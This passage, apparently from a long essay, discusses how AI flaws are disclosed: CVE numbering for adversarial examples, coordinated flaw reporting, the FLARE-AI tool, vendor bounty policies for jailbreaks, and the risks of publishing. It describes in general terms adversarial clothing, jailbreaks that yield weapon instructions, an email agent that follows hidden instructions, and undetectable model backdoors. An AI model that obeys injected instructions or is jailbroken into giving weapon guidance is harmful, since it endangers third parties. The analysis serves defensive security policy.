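Three of the note's four authors then worked with April Galyardt on a thought experiment about giving such flaws CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues began by filling in the missing score. The scoring system uses the reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach a neural network over the internet, automate the attack, and need neither a password nor any action by the user. The network might be steering a car, so the attack could do damage well beyond the network. These assumptions give the maximum score, 10.0.

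Spring and colleagues did not think this was reasonable either. A buffer overflow (a bug in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory) occurs in a particular product with particular uses, but gradient descent could be part of almost any system, so the worst case for a flaw in it is always terrible. They suspected the problem was the scoring system.

Next they checked the note against the official rules for CVE numbers and found that it seemed to qualify. Under these rules, a flaw that exists in every implementation should get a single number if there is no secure way to use the design, and nobody knew a secure way to train a network by gradient descent. The cryptographic algorithm MD5, which has its own CVE number, was a precedent.

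Even so, some of the authors and several of CERT/CC's analysts preferred to call the flaw a weakness, which is a general type of mistake that can lead to many separate vulnerabilities. A published weakness, CWE-1039, already covered classifiers that handle adversarial inputs badly. They were concerned that nobody owns gradient descent and could repair it, as a standards body can repair a flawed protocol. They also worried that many organisations must promptly fix any vulnerability with a CVE number, so assigning one to a flaw with no fix could leave those organisations permanently in breach of their own rules.

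The alternative was to assign CVE numbers to individual trained models. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular programs for detecting people, and Spring and colleagues imagined a CVE entry for those programs, "CVE-tee". Every released model would then have open CVEs, since none withstood an attacker who knew its defences. But a narrower report allows more useful advice. For example, a building's owner could require visitors to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern of heat is harder to make than a printed shirt.

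Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation, but they predicted a conflict over when to publish. Security researchers normally warn a vendor before they publish, whereas machine learning researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014, mostly without warning anyone. This was understandable when the target was a standard test network with no customers, but it is harder to defend when the same attack works on a product.

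### Why reports about models are hard to handle

An ordinary bug usually appears every time someone follows the steps in the report, but a model's failure may not. If a jailbreak works once in 20 attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. For the same reason, ten failed attempts after a repair can't show that the jailbreak has stopped working. Unannounced updates to the model make it even harder to reproduce a failure or confirm a repair.

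People also expect models to make mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one message is nearly useless, and even a report of thousands may only lead the vendor to add them to the training data. A report that explains an easy way to get any message through is much more valuable. For other models a single failure may be unacceptable, so someone has to decide case by case how high an error rate must be to count as a flaw.

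Repairs are also uncertain. A programmer can often find and replace a faulty line of code, but a model's developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or restrict what it is used for. Even then, the problem may return in the next version.

A single flaw can also affect many companies, because they build products on the same models or train different models in similar ways. Shared libraries cause the same problem in software, where CERT/CC's usual job is to contact all the affected vendors. Few people were doing this for AI. Carnegie Mellon began planning a dedicated response team in the summer of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people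 who find a problem in one model usually don't check whether other vendors have it too.

Finally, a flaw may cause harm without being a security problem in the usual sense. A hiring model can treat one group unfairly without leaking data or letting in an intruder. Reports of bias are also hard to check, because the submitted cases may themselves be a biased sample.

### A promise to measure the model against

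Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process for such problems, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The vendor therefore first has to state both in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The scope section lists known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within about a year.

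Someone who finds a flaw submits the inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how they violate the card. The vendor checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the report. The finder can appeal a rejection to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder. The system keeps the examples from accepted reports and tests later versions of the model on them, in case the flaw returns.

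The vendor could abuse this process by leaving every awkward problem out of the card. Cattell and colleagues partly guard against this with a rule that once enough people use a general-purpose model for some purpose, that purpose is in scope even if the vendor never intended it.

A more basic difficulty is that a detector can stay within the limits promised on its card even when an attack on it usually succeeds. In one of their examples, the promise is that a malware detector misses at most 10% of malicious files in each large customer's accumulated data. Suppose a customer receives 1,000 ordinary malicious files, of which the detector misses 50, and 20 files altered by an attacker, of which it misses 17. It has missed 67 of 1,020, or 6.6%, which is within the limit, although the attack worked 85% of the time. To make such an attack reportable, the card would have to include a promise about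 altered files, which most vendors would probably hesitate to make.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

By 2025, there were many places to report AI flaws but little agreement on how to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53.

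The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive the reports wanted more detail. Developers need to know which version of a model failed and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Some researchers who found flaws didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports at all.

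FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built in response, accepts reports of any flaw, whether or not it involves an attacker or has already caused harm. The person reporting first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool refers the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the images as evidence may be a crime.

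The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can have up to 30. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can keep the file or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves looking for unfixed flaws.

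One recipient is CERT/CC's existing coordination system, whose staff can check whether other vendors have the same flaw, contact them and issue CVE numbers. This directly addresses the problem McIlvenny described. However, nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and developers can ignore the reports it sends them. Someone can still spend an hour writing a thorough report about a flaw that the developer considers out of scope.

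### What developers will accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. What the policies covered varied with the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | In scope |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
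| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| False statements (hallucinations) | 17% |

Vendors were most willing to hear about flaws that resemble ordinary security problems, but most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved harmful content. Vendors may have a practical reason for this preference, since anyone can get a chatbot to make a false statement in minutes, and a company that paid for each one would soon run out of money. That is a better argument against paying for every report than against accepting reports.

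The largest developers also differ. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), the safety researchers Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both paid bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they couldn't see the criteria the company would use to judge their reports. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed.

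Anthropic treated jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently. Its unpaid programme for Claude Fable 5 accepted reports from anyone, without such an agreement. Finders could tell other affected companies, and could publish once they had agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced Anthropic to suspend access to the model days after its release. The programme shows that a developer can accept reports without silencing the people who send them.

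Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google said this was because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields, and it directed people to the feedback buttons in its products. The buttons let users complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

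Both authors have a stake in this, since Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has had reports ignored. But the programmes' written terms support their main complaint.

### Legal protection and legal duties

A researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to having broken the developer's rules, because testing for jailbreaks means asking for material that usage policies usually prohibit. Many software companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, a promise known as a safe harbour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes it applies to.

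Ilona Cohen and Dane Sherrets of the bounty platform HackerOne support stronger protection for independent researchers in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. The workshop that produced the proposals they endorse also led to FLARE-AI and to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports, bounties for AI flaws, and centres to coordinate the disclosure of flaws shared by many developers. For now, researchers' protection depends largely on what each company promises.

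Governments have mostly regulated other parts of the process. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process, as Cattell and colleagues note. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an example of emerging rules on reporting incidents. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, a loss or a breach of policy, so a rule about incidents doesn't oblige a developer to tell anyone about a jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has used.

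Liability may discourage developers from accepting reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of known risks could help people who later sue the developer for negligence. A duty to acknowledge reports would reduce the advantage of avoiding them.

### Does pessimism justify disclosure?

Many people who want better reporting believe that every AI system has exploitable flaws and that its developer can't find them all. If so, outsiders should look for the rest and share what they find. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* adds that many organisations don't know the AI systems they adopt are vulnerable, so disclosure would also inform them of the risk.

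The obvious objection is that disclosure helped ordinary software because somebody could fix the fault. If nobody can fix a model, publishing its flaws may just give attackers instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian criminals have used jailbreaks in cyberattacks.

Amer and colleagues' lower bound on the expected loss offers a rough way to compare the options. It is the product of the first three figures in each row below. The first row repeats the earlier example, and the other rows use invented numbers in which a public report doubles the share of attackers.

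| Response to the flaw | Chance that a user is an attacker | Chance that an attack succeeds | Loss from a success | Loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports it | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $1 million | $5 |
| Public report, no fix | 2 in 10,000 | 5% | $1 million | $10 |
| Public report, partial fix | 2 in 10,000 | 2% | $1 million | $4 |
| Private report, partial fix | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | $1 million | $2 |
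| Public report, no fix, but users limit what the system can do | 2 in 10,000 | 5% | $300,000 | $3 |

The objection therefore applies to the second row, where publication only increases the number of attackers, but not every flaw without a complete fix belongs in that row.

Partial fixes are common. Cylance's patch blocked the known strings and probably made new ones harder to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Work with PIPETTE by He and colleagues suggests that such protection depends on which tricks the examples cover, since agents trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks remained weak against others. Outside finders are therefore most useful when they report a trick that the developer's own tools have missed.

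Warnings help when the people who receive them can protect themselves. A company that learns that its email agent follows hidden instructions can remove the agent's access to payments. An administrator who distrusts an antivirus product can add a second one. The likely victims of a jailbreak, however, are people other than those warned, and they can't protect themselves by changing a setting. The developer can still restrict who may use the model or withdraw a dangerous capability, unless anyone can download the model and run it themselves.

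Finders can also limit what they publish and when. Skylight described its method immediately but held back the name of the game. Cattell and colleagues mention researchers who discovered how to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, told OpenAI, and waited the customary 90 days before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to inform all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time and allow a limited period for repairs. The finder could then publish a general account without the full prompts or harmful answers.

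Some flaws may not stay secret for long. Writing about ordinary software in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) argued that people should treat any flaw found with a public AI model as already known, because someone else may have found it with the same model. Several groups had reported the same flaw while it was still secret. Tools for attacking language models are also becoming automated, so this probably applies to jailbreaks too. The first row of the table would then get worse over time even if nobody published anything. But Bachmeyer's remedy is to abandon secrecy and finish a patch in public as quickly as possible, which doesn't help much when no patch exists.

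General and specific reports also carry different risks. Attackers learned almost nothing from VU#425163, because researchers had been publishing such attacks for years. A working prompt that gets weapon instructions from a current model could do serious harm the day it was published. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argues that reports should include working attacks more often, because many published attacks ignore practical obstacles such as poor lighting or extra sensors. This is a good reason to give the attack to the developer and an independent coordinator, who need to judge how serious it is. The public usually needs only a description of what the attack achieves and which products it affects.

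### How much pessimism the argument needs

Neither the case for outside reports nor NIST's advice to keep updating filters depends on a proof that secure models are impossible, so Vassilev's theorem and the geometric results about classifiers add little to the case for reports. A theorem that some bad input exists also wouldn't show that an outsider is likely to find it, or that anyone would benefit from hearing about it.

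The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke are much better evidence. Their designers had already tried to break them, which supports the claim that developers miss flaws that other people can find. Goodfellow's calculation about repeated attacks shows why even rare errors are worth reporting.

The argument for disclosure also requires some optimism that attackers can't immediately and effortlessly replace every blocked attack. If they could, reports to developers would achieve very little. The partial successes of adversarial training, the newer language models of 2026 and designs like CaMeL suggest that they can't, and each gives developers a useful way to act on a report.

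The backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues describe are an exception, because if no efficient test can detect a backdoor, inviting more outsiders to test the finished model won't reveal it. A useful report would have to come from someone who knows how the company trained the model and where its random numbers came from.
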